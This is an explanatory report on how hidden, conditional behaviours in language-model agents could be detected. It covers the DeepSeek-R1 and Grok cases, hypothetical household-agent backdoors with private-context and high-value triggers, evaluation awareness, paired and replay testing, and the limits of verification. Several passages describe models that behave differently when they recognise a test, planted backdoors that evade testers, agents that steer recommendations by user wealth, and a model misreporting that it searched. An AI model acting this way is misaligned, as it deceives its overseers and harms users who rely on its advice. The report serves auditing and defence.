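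In CrowdStrike's tests, 19 percent of DeepSeek-R1's answers had security vulnerabilities when the prompt had no added context. When the system prompt described the code as being for an industrial control system based in Tibet, 27.2 percent did. This is an increase of 8.2 percentage points, or about one more vulnerable program in every 12 requests. Relative to the original 19 percent, the increase is 43 percent, which CrowdStrike reported as almost 50 percent.

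The test collected only 250 answers for each version of the system prompt, and detecting a shift of this size reliably takes 430 per version. A rate of 27.2 percent means 68 of the 250 answers were vulnerable. If the baseline also came from 250 answers, 47 or 48 of them were vulnerable. This gap is about 2.2 standard errors, so in a single comparison planned in advance, chance would produce a gap at least this large in either direction about 3 percent of the time.

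But CrowdStrike had 120 versions to compare with the baseline. Even if none had an effect, one or two would be expected to look at least this much worse by chance. With the usual correction for that many comparisons, the gap would have to reach about 3.5 standard errors, or a vulnerability rate of about 33 percent, to be statistically significant. CrowdStrike reports statistically significant effects for several additions but does not name its test or mention a correction. If it chose the Tibet example because the increase was large, the true increase is probably smaller than the reported one.

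A better analysis would compare each task with itself across versions, since every version included the same 50 tasks. This removes the differences between easy and hard tasks. If those differences account for half the variation in the answers, the gap becomes 3.1 standard errors, which is stronger evidence but still short of 3.5.

CrowdStrike could also combine results from versions that mention the same location or group. Its list contains 13 named organizations, 12 other contexts (including no context) and 9 locations or groups (including none). These give exactly 121 versions if each named organization appeared alone and every other context appeared with every location or group. In that case, Tibet appeared in 12 versions, with 3,000 answers in total. An average increase of four points across those answers would be 3.8 standard errors, and CrowdStrike would make only eight comparisons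 instead of 120. The post gives rates only for the baseline and the Tibetan control system, so readers can't do this calculation.

The automated judge is another source of uncertainty. CrowdStrike compared its scores with a person's on 85 answers and found it 91 percent accurate at identifying vulnerable code. Mistakes that are equally common with and without a trigger would make a real difference look smaller. For example, if the judge wrongly flagged 9 percent of secure answers and missed 9 percent of vulnerable ones, true rates of 12 and 22 percent would appear as 19 and 27 percent. But the judge is also a language model, and it might score code that mentions Tibet more harshly. The 85 answers average less than one per version of the prompt, too few to rule this out.

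The evidence that the model treats some groups differently is stronger. It refused to write code for Falun Gong 45 percent of the time, while Western models almost always complied. In some of these cases, the model wrote a detailed plan for the task in its visible reasoning, then refused in one line. Since CrowdStrike ran the model without outside filters, the refusals must have come from the model itself.

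In a follow-up test, CrowdStrike asked the model for a website for a Uyghur community and found severe security flaws every time, such as an administrator's page that anyone could open. A similar request for a football fan club produced less serious flaws. CrowdStrike does not say how many times it ran either request, so the comparison is more useful as an illustration than as a measurement.

CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. Chinese law requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and training for this might have taught the model to associate certain names with bad qualities, which could then have affected its code in a form of the emergent misalignment described earlier. CrowdStrike did not test this explanation and says it lacks the information to determine the cause. Anyone could still check the effect, because the weights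 are public. They could rerun only the baseline and the Tibetan control system, with 430 answers for each, and would not need to correct for 120 comparisons.

### A chatbot that looked up its owner's opinions

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released its chatbot Grok 4 late on Wednesday, 9 July 2025 (date inferred from the Associated Press story *Musk's latest Grok chatbot searches for billionaire mogul's views before answering questions*, in The Journal). By Friday, several users had noticed that it sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering controversial questions.

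Willison (2025), in *Grok*, describes how an independent researcher followed up on these reports and reproduced the behavior on his first attempt, using an ordinary $22.50 subscription. He asked Grok whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians and requested a one-word answer. The interface showed Grok searching X for Musk's posts on the subject, with a note that his stance could provide context. Grok then answered "Israel". The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports similar behavior on questions about abortion and immigration.

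The trigger depended on small changes in wording. When Willison changed "who do you support" to "who should one support", Grok ran several general searches and gave a long comparison of both sides. The behavior also varied between runs: when another user asked the original question, Grok searched for its own earlier statements instead, then answered "Palestine". A political bias test that asked only what people in general should think could have missed the searches for Musk.

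Willison doubted that xAI had planned this. Grok readily repeated its system prompt, which told it to look for a range of sources and did not mention Musk. He guessed that Grok looked up Musk's views when asked for its own because it could identify xAI as its maker and Musk as xAI's owner. On 15 July, xAI gave nearly the same explanation and added an instruction to the prompt not to base answers on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

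xAI had an obvious interest in calling the behavior a mistake, but its explanation is more credible because Willison had reached much the same conclusion four days earlier from the model's visible reasoning. Nobody outside the company has shown that the behavior was intentional. The new instruction addresses the searches, but it does not change what the model learned in training about who owns xAI.

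The behavior would have been much harder to recognize if users had seen only the answers, because a one-word answer of "Israel" does not show how the model reached it. Suppose a tester asked 20 yes-or-no questions on which Musk's views were known, and Grok agreed with him on 15. A model that answered at random would agree with him at least that often only about 2 percent of the time, so the tester would have reason to suspect that the agreement was not chance. She still could not tell whether Grok had looked up Musk's opinions or had learned similar ones from its training data.

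### Why people noticed

The West Virginia team found the excess emissions by changing the test distribution. It did not need to suspect cheating or know how the software worked, because almost any ordinary trip included the trigger. CrowdStrike started from a specific suspicion of political bias, which it says was fairly easy to anticipate. It put the sensitive subjects into coding requests, whereas earlier public research had mostly asked openly political questions. Grok's users could see the searches on the screen.

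The testers could also compare the suspicious results with others. The researchers had laboratory readings for the same Volkswagens, CrowdStrike had answers to the same tasks without the additions, and Willison had Grok's reply to a slightly different question. Without these comparisons, a high emissions reading or a vulnerable program could easily have looked like an ordinary fault.

The owner of the household agent can already test it on her own correspondence and for specific behaviors she suspects. CrowdStrike also advises companies to test AI agents in the setting where they will use them. If the company shows her a log of the agent's searches and actions, the log would help her more with the payment backdoor than with the hidden preference for Pellworth. An unexpected payment is a separate entry that she can check against an invoice, but the log might show nothing unusual when the agent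 adds a tin of tea to a list of presents.

### Cases that nobody has found

People can count only the conditional behaviors they have discovered. Suppose they know of three. If people eventually discover 90 percent of such behaviors, there are probably only three or four in total. If they discover only 1 percent, there could be 300. The three known cases fit both possibilities equally well, so a buyer can't use them to estimate how many remain undiscovered.

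The known cases are also unlikely to resemble the undiscovered ones. Volkswagen's software raised emissions on most trips, CrowdStrike tested famous political controversies, and Grok displayed its searches. A trigger phrase known only to an attacker would give testers none of these clues.

Discovery times have the same bias. Imagine 100 hidden behaviors that all entered use on the same day. Half are easy to find, with an average discovery time of one year, and half are hard, with an average of 100 years. If the chance of discovery for each kind stays constant over time, the situation after five years would be:

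| Kind of behavior | Present at the start | Found after five years | Still hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to find | 50 | about 50 | fewer than 1 |
| Hard to find | 50 | 2 or 3 | about 48 |

About 95 percent of the known cases would be ones that were easy to find, and most would have been found within a year or so. Someone who studied only those cases might conclude that hidden behaviors are usually easy to find and rarely stay hidden for long, even though nearly half of the original 100 would still be hidden.

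After one hidden device is discovered, a deliberate search can reveal more, as happened with diesel cars. Contag and colleagues analyzed engine software instead of measuring exhaust. They wrote a program to search for Volkswagen's device and found possible copies in 406 of 926 software files, which covered more than a dozen models over eight years. They also identified a different, timer-based device in the Fiat 500X, after European road tests had raised questions about Fiat Chrysler's emissions.

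The ICCT later analyzed European diesel cars built before road testing became part of the approval process in 2017, and set a threshold above which it considered emissions suspicious. Emissions exceeded that threshold in 85 percent of tests on one generation of cars and 77 percent on the next, across about 1,400 government tests under controlled conditions. The ICCT considers a prohibited device the likely explanation, but high emissions alone don't prove intent, as was also true of the first Volkswagen measurements.

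These searches are more informative than a list of scandals because they report how many files or tests the researchers examined as well as how many looked suspicious. But they do not give the share of all cars with a device, because the 406 files include many versions of the same software and governments may have chosen cars that already seemed suspicious. The program that searched for Volkswagen's device could also miss one that worked differently.

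Researchers could count conditional behaviors in language models by applying the same tests to a defined set of released models and publishing every result, including the clean ones. CrowdStrike tested models from several companies, but most of the politically sensitive details it added to its prompts concerned subjects that the Chinese government restricts, so a Western model with different sensitivities could have passed. CrowdStrike acknowledges that other models might have triggers of their own.

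Two independent searches of the same models would give a rough estimate of how many behaviors both had missed. Suppose one team found ten behaviors and another found eight, with four in common. The second team found 40 percent of the first team's behaviors. If it also found 40 percent of all the behaviors, there are 20 in total. The teams found 14 between them, so they missed about six. This calculation assumes that a behavior missed by one team is no harder for the other to find. Two teams that relied on prompting could easily miss the same secret phrase, and their estimate would then be too low.

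## Triggers tied to private context and high-value moments

Volkswagen's trigger was ordinary driving, and Grok's was an ordinary question about politics, so strangers could find both. They are much less likely to find private-context triggers, which depend on facts that appear only in one user's files and history, or high-value triggers, which depend on a rare decision with a lot at stake, such as a large transfer, a contract or a choice of insurer.

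Suppose the household's agent has a hidden preference for Ashlow, a fictional chain of care homes. The preference has a private-context trigger, so the agent shows it only when the family's email contains both hospital letters about an elderly parent and a statement showing savings above $100,000. If that family asks for a shortlist of care homes, the agent puts Ashlow first, but it gives other families a fair list.

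One change gives the payment backdoor from earlier sections a high-value trigger. The agent still asks the owner before paying a plumber's new bank account, but it pays without asking when the amount is over $50,000. The family might meet this condition only when it pays the deposit on a house.

A private fact can affect an answer even if the request doesn't mention it. *MEMORY Wins All* (2026) describes personal agents, such as OpenClaw, that run on the user's own computer and keep a file of facts and preferences. The software adds this file to the system prompt, so something the agent noted in March is part of the input when it books a hotel in October.

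### Why pooled tests miss them

Suppose owners of the same agent pool ten million test prompts, and none triggers a bad action. By the rule of three, the rate of bad actions on prompts like theirs is at most about 3 in 10 million. At that rate, a household making 18,250 requests a year would expect one bad action in about 180 years.

But if none of the pooled prompts contains the trigger, the answers would be clean no matter how the model behaves when the trigger is present. If the family meets the condition twice a year and the model then acts badly 70 percent of the time, the family should expect 1.4 bad actions a year, about 250 times what the bound seemed to allow. The chance of at least one is 91 percent. Another ten billion prompts from the same community would not help. In one of Srivastava's examples, which also depends on the user, a benchmark contains few toxic prompts, but some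 later users write them most of the time.

Owners could instead run the tests privately on their own records and share only the verdicts. If 5,000 of them each tested a year of requests, they would cover about 91 million requests. But a fact about a family may stay the same all year, so each household could count as only one test of a private-context trigger. If all 5,000 were clean, the upper bound on the share of affected households would be 3 in 5,000, or 0.06 percent. That bound is useful to a family that resembles the others in the group, but of little use to a journalist or a judge whom an attacker might have singled out.

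### Evidence that models respond to who is asking

Some models give different answers to different people. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) put a short biography of the user before each of 1,817 multiple-choice questions and gave them to GPT-4, Claude Opus and Llama 3 8B. On the questions about common misconceptions, all three models were less accurate when the biography described someone with little education or a non-native speaker of English, and accuracy dropped most for users who were both. Claude refused almost 11 percent of questions from less educated non-native speakers, compared with 3.61 percent when there was no biography.

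These models are now old, and a language model wrote most of the biographies, which may have exaggerated the traits. But newer work also finds that answers depend on the user. *Lost in Translation* (2026) reports that people whose prompts are less organized or use a narrower vocabulary tend to get answers with the same weaknesses.

The most relevant evidence for the household comes from *Et Tu, Brute?*, in which Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models as personal agents. They invented 32 users, one for every combination of five yes-or-no traits, such as being wealthy. Every user made the same kind of neutral request, such as mentioning a meeting in Chicago, and the agent recommended five options from a fixed list of 200. Depending on the condition, the agent could look up the user's profile or read their email. Across about 325,000 runs, the agents chose among flights, health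 insurance plans and graduate programs.

Eight of the models consistently recommended more expensive options to wealthier users. Claude Opus 4.8 had the largest gap, at $198 for flights and $284 a month for insurance. Nobody had told the agents to consider wealth. When they had to infer it from email, the gap in flight prices was on average a third as large. When they could see only the subject lines, there was no significant gap.

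Hiding one trait did not reliably reduce the gap. Blocking financial information mostly removed it, but when Priyanshu and colleagues blocked employment information instead, GPT-5.5's insurance gap grew from $122 to $171 a month. They suspect the models relied more on the remaining signs of wealth.

The users and their emails were invented, and the division into rich and poor was sharper than in real life. Wealth also affects many requests, unlike a narrow trigger. The experiments show that private facts can change an agent's recommendations without anyone planning it, but they don't show how often this happens with rarer facts.

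No one appears to have published an experiment that plants a trigger dependent on one person's files, or on the size of a decision, and then measures how often testers find it. Lamerton and Roger came closest, because the secret loyalty they planted in a model appeared only when a user held certain extreme views. But the users revealed their views in conversation, and the model gave advice without acting on anyone's accounts.

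### Replaying old records

An owner who runs the model on her own computer can test it on her private records without sending them to anyone. The simplest test is to replay old requests and look for answers that seem wrong.

OpenAI has used a similar method to predict how new models will behave. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, cut each one off after a user's message, and had a newer model write the next answer. They analyzed about 1.3 million conversations and measured 20 kinds of misbehavior. When the real rate of a misbehavior changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, the replays usually predicted the direction of the change. For the kinds of misbehavior where the researchers could compare the replays with a set of deliberately difficult prompts,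 the replays were right 92 percent of the time and the difficult prompts 54 percent.

The largest prediction error involved a model that used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched. The replays predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the real rate was 35.2. Most of the large errors seem to have come from differences between the replay software and the real service.

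This problem is worse for agents because their actions depend on the state of the world. If the owner replays a request to pay the plumber, the bill is already paid and the web page with his details may have changed. She also doesn't want a test to send real money. In a test on coding agents, Williams and colleagues had a second model imitate the tools, using the original conversation, a copy of the code from that date, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. A third model then tried to tell the real continuation from the simulated one. It mistook the simulation for the real one 49.5 percent of the time when the second model had these resources, compared with 11.6 percent without them. A household could prepare for similar tests by saving what its agent's tools return.

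Replays cover only situations the family has already met. Five years of records contain about 91,000 requests but perhaps ten large decisions. Even if all ten replays were clean, the upper bound on the failure rate for large decisions would be 26 percent. Repeating the replays would not add new decisions. Lowering the bound to 1 percent would require clean replays of 299 different decisions, which would take about 150 years to accumulate at two a year.

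She could get enough cases sooner by inventing, say, 300 house purchases, insurance renewals and building contracts, using her real accounts and correspondence. If the model made no mistakes on them, that would put an upper bound of 1 percent on its failure rate for invented decisions. The bound would apply to real decisions only if the invented ones resembled them and the model treated both alike.

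### Changing one fact at a time

A paired test compares a model's answers to two versions of a request that differ in a single fact. The owner only needs to know whether that fact should change the answer, not what the right answer is.

*Same Person, Different Advice* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) used this design to audit financial advice from seven current models. The researchers took 800 real households from an American survey that asked the same people twice, two years apart, how much investment risk they would accept. Across the wider survey panel, 41 percent changed their answer. The researchers gave each model two descriptions of every household, identical except for that answer, and asked what share of its savings should be in stocks. When the answer had changed, the recommended share moved by 24 to 35 percentage points on average. When the researchers sent an identical prompt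 twice, the share moved by only 0.6 to 4.2 points, so random sampling could not explain the difference.

Suppose the household's owner suspects that the agent favors a fictional insurer, Corvane, when the family has money. She writes 100 insurance requests, each with five reasonable quotes. She runs every request twice, once with a bank statement showing $4,000 and once with one showing $84,000. The results are:

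| | Corvane recommended with $84,000 | Another insurer with $84,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Corvane recommended with $4,000 | 14 | 6 |
| Another insurer with $4,000 | 18 | 62 |

The agent recommended Corvane 20 times with the smaller balance and 32 times with the larger one. The 76 requests with the same outcome in both versions give her no evidence about the effect of the balance. Of the other 24, 18 moved toward Corvane and 6 moved away. If the balance had no effect, each change would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 2.3 percent of the time.

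That is suggestive, but she may have tried other facts too. If she had tested 20 facts that made no difference, she would have had about a 37 percent chance of at least one result this uneven. She should repeat the test on 200 new requests. If the effect is real, she can expect about 36 changes toward Corvane and 12 away, a split that chance would produce less than once in a thousand tries. She should also consider whether a sensible adviser would treat the two balances differently, because a family with more savings can afford a policy that covers less of each claim.

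### Why combinations of facts defeat the test

A paired test can miss a trigger that needs several facts at once. Suppose the agent favors Corvane only if the family has savings, has no financial adviser and must renew its insurance this month. If her test requests contain only one of these facts, changing a single fact can't complete the trigger. If they contain all three, removing any one switches the preference off, and the test detects it. Her records are therefore most useful for triggers whose conditions the family already meets, and less useful for those it will meet next year.

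Redundant facts cause a different problem. If either a bank statement or a letter from an investment firm is enough to trigger the preference, removing only one changes nothing. Similarly, the insurance agents still inferred wealth after Priyanshu and colleagues blocked employment information.

She could test every combination, as Priyanshu and colleagues did with five traits and 32 users. But each extra yes-or-no fact doubles the number of combinations, so twenty facts make more than a million.

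A more efficient design sets all 20 facts at random in every request. A trigger that needs three of them then appears in one request out of eight, and she can use the same runs to study every fact. But if the full trigger raises Corvane's share from 20 to 32 percent, each of its three facts raises it by only 3 points on average. By the formula for comparing two error rates, she would need about 5,900 runs to detect that reliably, compared with about 410 for the 12-point difference.

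Random variation also works only for facts she thinks to include. Many facts, such as the name of a hospital or the date of a wedding, have far more than two possible values. If the trigger is one particular surname, she would have to try that surname.

### When the model recognizes a rehearsal

A house purchase invented for a test may not look real to the model. Researchers use the term evaluation awareness for a model's ability to tell a test from real use. If a payload appears only when the input looks real, a test the model recognizes won't reveal it.

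*Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) found that a model's internal activity distinguished test prompts from real ones, although nobody had trained it to make the distinction. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found the same in all six models it examined.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured whether models can tell tests from real use when asked. They collected 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and had 12 models read each one and answer up to five questions about where it came from. They scored each model by the chance that it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing scores 0.5. The models scored from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model in each company's family did best.

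These scores measure an ability that a model might never use unprompted. They also depend on the choice of transcripts. Every model rated real conversations with Claude as more natural than those with other models, whatever their content, and Li and colleagues attributed about 11 percent of the variation in scores to which model had written the transcript.

Ordinary safety tests can be very easy for a model to spot. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify its own transcripts, it labeled 98.9 to 100 percent of the transcripts in each group of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.38 percent of real conversations. It relied mostly on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions. The rate for replayed conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate for real ones, which strongly supports testing with past conversations.

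A model can behave differently when it recognizes a test. *Value Leakage* (2026) studied models whose values biased their answers without their users knowing. Adding a sentence saying that the prompt was part of a test greatly reduced the bias. An owner can't rule out this effect by asking the model afterward whether it thought it was being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) points out that the reply doesn't show whether the model recognized the test while it was answering.

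Suppose the house-deposit backdoor works 70 percent of the time, but only when the model takes the situation as real. If the model recognizes 90 percent of rehearsals as tests, the payload appears in 7 percent of them, and the owner needs 42 rehearsals to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it. If it recognizes 99 percent, she needs 427. These figures assume that some rehearsals are convincing. If every rehearsal contains the same giveaway, such as a bank balance that never changes after a transfer, no number of rehearsals will be enough.

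### Attempts to make tests realistic

*When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) lists differences between tests and real use that could reveal a test to the model, including prompt structure, available tools, formatting and whether earlier actions have lasting effects. A tester can remove some of these differences by copying the real environment.

In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) copied the tools and messages of Claude Code, a coding agent, and ran tasks drawn from their own institute's use of it. They asked several models to distinguish these runs from real ones. Most did no better than chance, and the best was right 62 percent of the time. But when the task gave the model a chance to sabotage safety research, all the models still found it more test-like than real work.

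The case study therefore separates suspicion caused by the environment from suspicion caused by the task. A more realistic environment can reduce the first kind, but high-stakes tasks may always seem like tests. This matters less if those tasks are as common in real use as in testing, because the model would then be just as suspicious of the real ones. For the household, a real $50,000 transfer might look as much like a test as an invented one, and the rehearsal would then be a fair guide to the agent's behavior. Souly and colleagues found no sabotage, but they acknowledge that a model could still sabotage work in response to some other trigger.

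Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, tried to improve Petri, the automated auditing program. At each turn, Petri wrote four versions of its next message or tool response. A copy of the model under test criticized each version, and Petri rewrote each one twice, then continued with the one the copy judged most realistic. The researchers then measured how often the model judged the audit more realistic than a real conversation. If it could not tell them apart, it would choose the audit half the time.

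| Model under test | Ordinary Petri | Improved Petri |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |

Even the improved audits were far from 50 percent, and they cost about as much as giving ordinary Petri 235 turns instead of 30. They also drifted further from the behavior the auditor meant to test, especially with GPT-5.5.

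*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) continues real sessions with an AI agent and measures whether the continuations are less realistic than the originals. The owner could do the same by adding an invented message about new bank details to a real email exchange with an estate agent. This would leave fewer signs of a test than inventing the whole purchase herself.

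A developer could also train a model to ignore the difference. Santos-Grueiro trained models so that simple probes of their internal activity would have trouble detecting whether they were in a test. This suppressed planted misbehavior in three controlled settings without a measurable loss of usefulness. In some cases, though, the probes could still detect the difference, and stronger training sometimes brought the misbehavior back. A user could try this on a local copy, but clean test results afterward would apply only to the retrained model.

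### Judging a recommendation afterward

Even if the payload appears, the owner may not recognize it. A transfer to the wrong account clearly harms someone, but a recommendation of Corvane or Ashlow could be either bad advice or what an honest adviser would have said.

Priyanshu and colleagues faced this difficulty in their results. Wealthier travelers may want a better seat, so a more expensive recommendation could serve them well. The agents' behavior was clearly wrong only when the user had asked for the cheapest option. On those requests, Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended flights averaging $336 to wealthy users and $128 to poor ones, and the models rarely mentioned that they had considered anything besides price. The gaps for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8 were about $20. In the financial advice audit, Bakshi and colleagues likewise measured how much the recommendations changed and did not claim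 that any client was worse off. They note that clients can't see what advice they would have received if they had answered differently.

An insurer's faults may not show until the family makes a large claim, which could be 15 years away or never happen. Even then, the owner can't know how another insurer would have treated her.

She could look for a pattern instead. Suppose an honest agent would recommend Corvane 20 percent of the time and a disloyal one 70 percent. A single recommendation is then 3.5 times as likely from the disloyal agent, which would raise a 1 percent suspicion to 3.4 percent. Three independent recommendations in three years would raise it to 30 percent. But an honest agent would often advise a family to stay with its current insurer, so the second and third recommendations are much weaker evidence than the first.

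The owner can check a recommendation more easily if she states her requirements before the agent answers. In the experiments by Priyanshu and colleagues, giving a maximum price in dollars brought the gap between rich and poor users close to zero for most of the capable models. The owner could ask for the cheapest policy that covers the house for $400,000 with a deductible of no more than $500, then compare the answer with the quotes. She can't set a similar limit on how fairly an insurer handles claims, because the quotes don't show it.

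## Average-usage assurance and worst-case guarantees for a personal agent

The household's owner could ask for two different assurances about her agent. An average-usage assurance is a claim, with confidence c, that bad behavior is rarer than p over typical use. A worst-case guarantee is a claim that the bad behavior occurs on no input in a specified set. Tests that find no bad behavior can support the first. The second needs a check that covers every input in the set, which nobody can yet do for a large language model. She may do better to limit how much harm the agent can cause.

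### What each claim promises

Anyone giving an average-usage assurance has to define the bad behavior and specify the population of inputs, the rate p and the confidence c, where c means the same as in the rule of three.

A worst-case guarantee names a set of inputs instead of a population. Random sampling gives almost any reply some tiny probability, so a strict guarantee would be false for nearly every model. A usable version sets a ceiling ε, such as one in a billion:

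for every input x in the set, chance of bad behavior on x ≤ ε

A model can have a low average failure rate and still fail every time on certain inputs. If a model fails only on requests containing a trigger, always fails on those, and the trigger appears in one request in 20,000, its average failure rate is the same as that of a model with a 1 in 20,000 chance of failing on every request. An average-usage assurance of at most 1 failure in 10,000 requests holds for both models, while a worst-case guarantee that no request has more than a one in a billion chance of failure rules out both.

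| Evidence | Average-usage assurance | Worst-case guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Clean tests drawn from typical use | Supports it for that population | Covers only the inputs tested |
| A search for bad prompts that finds none | Little support, because the prompts are not typical | Weak support that depends on the skill of the search |
| One confirmed failure in 100,000 typical tests | Still allows a rate of up to about 1 in 21,000 | Disproves it |
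| A proof, or a check of every input in the set | Supports it if use stays within the set | Establishes it |

### Weighing errors by their cost

Suppose the owner compares two agents that each handle 18,250 requests a year and make two mistakes. One makes them on trivial tasks, such as ordering the wrong bread, at $5 a mistake, while the other makes them on payments, at $5,000 a mistake. Both are 99.989 percent accurate, but their mistakes cost her $10 and $10,000 a year.

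To include the cost, she can divide her requests into kinds. If there are N requests of one kind in a year, the agent gets a share p of them wrong, and each error costs ℓ on average, that kind costs her N × p × ℓ a year. Adding up all the kinds gives

expected yearly loss = N₁p₁ℓ₁ + N₂p₂ℓ₂ + …

Dividing by 18,250 gives a loss per request of about a twentieth of a cent for one agent and 55 cents for the other. The ordinary score treats every error as equally costly.

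Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) use a similar measure in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They multiply the chance that an agent breaks a rule by the average severity when it does, counting low severity as 0.25, medium as 0.5 and high as 1. Across the 15 models they tested on simulated customer service, wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation.

Rabanser and colleagues' severity scale would give the household's two agents nearly the same score. If the $5 errors count as low severity and the $5,000 errors as high, the agents score 0.99997 and 0.99989, because the scale treats a high-severity error as only four times as bad as a low-severity one, while a $5,000 error costs a thousand times as much as a $5 one. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an average can hide rare, severe failures.

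By the rule of three, a year without errors is still consistent with a rate of up to about three errors a year in each kind of task. Three errors would cost her $15 in the trivial tasks and $15,000 in payments, so she has reason to test payments much more heavily than their share of her requests.

Even the expected loss doesn't distinguish frequent small losses from rare large ones. An agent that makes 2,000 errors of $5 a year and one that loses $50,000 once every five years both cost $10,000 a year on average. The owner would notice five or six small errors a day and stop using the first agent within a week. The second has an 18 percent chance each year of causing a loss that the family might not recover from. The owner should therefore also estimate the probability of a loss larger than she can absorb. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, describe mostly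 harmless failures with a few catastrophic ones as a common pattern for agents.

### When correction is enough

Paul Christiano (2021), in *low stakes alignment*, calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions, so that only average behavior matters, over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system. In such situations, developers don't have to anticipate every difficult input. They can train the model on the decisions that come up. If the inputs change, the model may behave badly for a while, but it will adapt before it does much damage.

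In Christiano's formal version, ρ is the most damage one decision can do, and k is the number of decisions the system makes before retraining can take effect, so ρ × k is the most damage it can do in that time. The goal is that over T decisions, the total shortfall compared with a well-behaved model grows no faster than ρ × k × √T, so that the average shortfall per decision shrinks over time. Standard theory gives such a bound for simple learning problems, but Christiano has only informal reasons to expect it for neural networks. He also assumes that somebody can judge the decisions accurately.

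A user can't retrain her personal agent, but she can change its instructions, take a task away from it, or switch to another company's agent. If the agent places eight grocery orders a month, the worst mistake on any order costs $40, and she checks the receipts monthly, she can lose at most $320 before she acts. If the agent can transfer $50,000 to a new account, a single bad transfer could lose the full amount before she checks.

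Average assurance plus correction is enough when errors are small, visible and reversible:

| Task | Small? | Visible? | Reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a dentist's appointment | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Drafting an email that she reads before sending | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Paying the usual water bill | Yes | On the next statement | Usually |
| Sending an email that she has not read | Sometimes | Often not | No |
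| Paying a supplier's new bank account | No | Perhaps weeks later | Often not |
| Recommending an insurer or a care home | No | Perhaps never | With difficulty |

The first three tasks meet the condition and resemble most of her requests. The other three are high-stakes because errors would be corrected too late or never. Rabanser and colleagues similarly argue that an agent that fails unpredictably on a tenth of its tasks may be a useful assistant to someone who reviews its work but is unacceptable if it works alone.

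### Training against the worst case

Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*, tried to build a system that would avoid even a single catastrophic failure in use. They used injuries in fiction as a harmless stand-in for catastrophes. Given three sentences of a story, the system had to add a fourth in which nobody was injured. One model wrote candidate sentences, and a second model, the classifier, rejected any that it gave more than about a 0.2 percent chance of describing an injury. Contractors searched for sentences that described an injury but that the classifier accepted, and the researchers retrained it on them.

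The training made the classifier's failures harder to find. The contractors' average time to find a failure rose from 13 to 26 minutes with a tool that suggested word changes, and from 20 to 44 minutes without it. But on ordinary story text, the classifier missed 2 of 2,447 injurious sentences both before and after the training.

Ziegler was more critical four months later, in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (2022). He wrote that the project fell well short of its goal and that the tone of its original announcement had been too positive. A colleague took only about 40 minutes to write a sentence in which a character's eyes explode and he dies, and the classifier gave the sentence a 0.10 percent chance of describing an injury. Ziegler suspected that much of the apparent improvement came from the classifier learning to recognize the contractors' style of attack. He did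 not think the project showed that adversarial training can't work, since the team had used small models and trained mostly on borderline examples.

In the 2024 *Sleeper Agents* experiment, adversarial training taught backdoored models to distinguish the real trigger from near misses. *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (2024) describes a method in which developers disturb a model's internal activations during training, so they don't need to find a bad prompt first. Neither kind of training gives a worst-case guarantee. Even if testers need longer to find a failure after training, a more skilled or patient attacker may still find one.

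### How far proofs reach

Without the weights, a tester can prove a worst-case guarantee only by trying every input. Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* that the number of queries this takes grows with the size of the set of inputs. There are too many possible prompts of realistic length to try them all, just as there are too many possible long trigger phrases to search.

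With access to a model's weights, a program called a verifier can analyze many inputs at once. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, give an example with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1. A tiny network computes y₁ = x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = x₁ − x₂, then outputs z = y₁ + y₂. Since z always equals 2x₁, it never exceeds 2. A fast verifier that tracks only the range of each number computes a range of −2 to 2 for both y₁ and y₂, and therefore a range of −4 to 4 for z.

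A single calculation by this verifier could not prove that z never exceeds 3. Splitting each input's range in half and repeating the calculation for the four combinations would prove it, because none of them allows z to exceed 3. With 100 inputs, however, halving each range gives about 10^30 combinations. More careful methods need fewer splits, but for a common type of network the problem is NP-complete, so every known method can take exponential time in the worst case.

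According to the survey *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025), verifiers run out of time or give uselessly loose answers above roughly 10 million parameters. The smallest model that Lamerton and Roger audited is 150 times that size. Researchers are still extending the limit, and Vorobyov and Ilyushin report a complete proof for an image classifier. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), summarizes the seventh yearly competition for verifiers, which compared their speed and the size of problem they could handle.

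Proofs about language models cover much smaller claims than the household needs:

- Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, proved minimum accuracy levels for small models that pick the largest number in a list. This is a proof of average performance.
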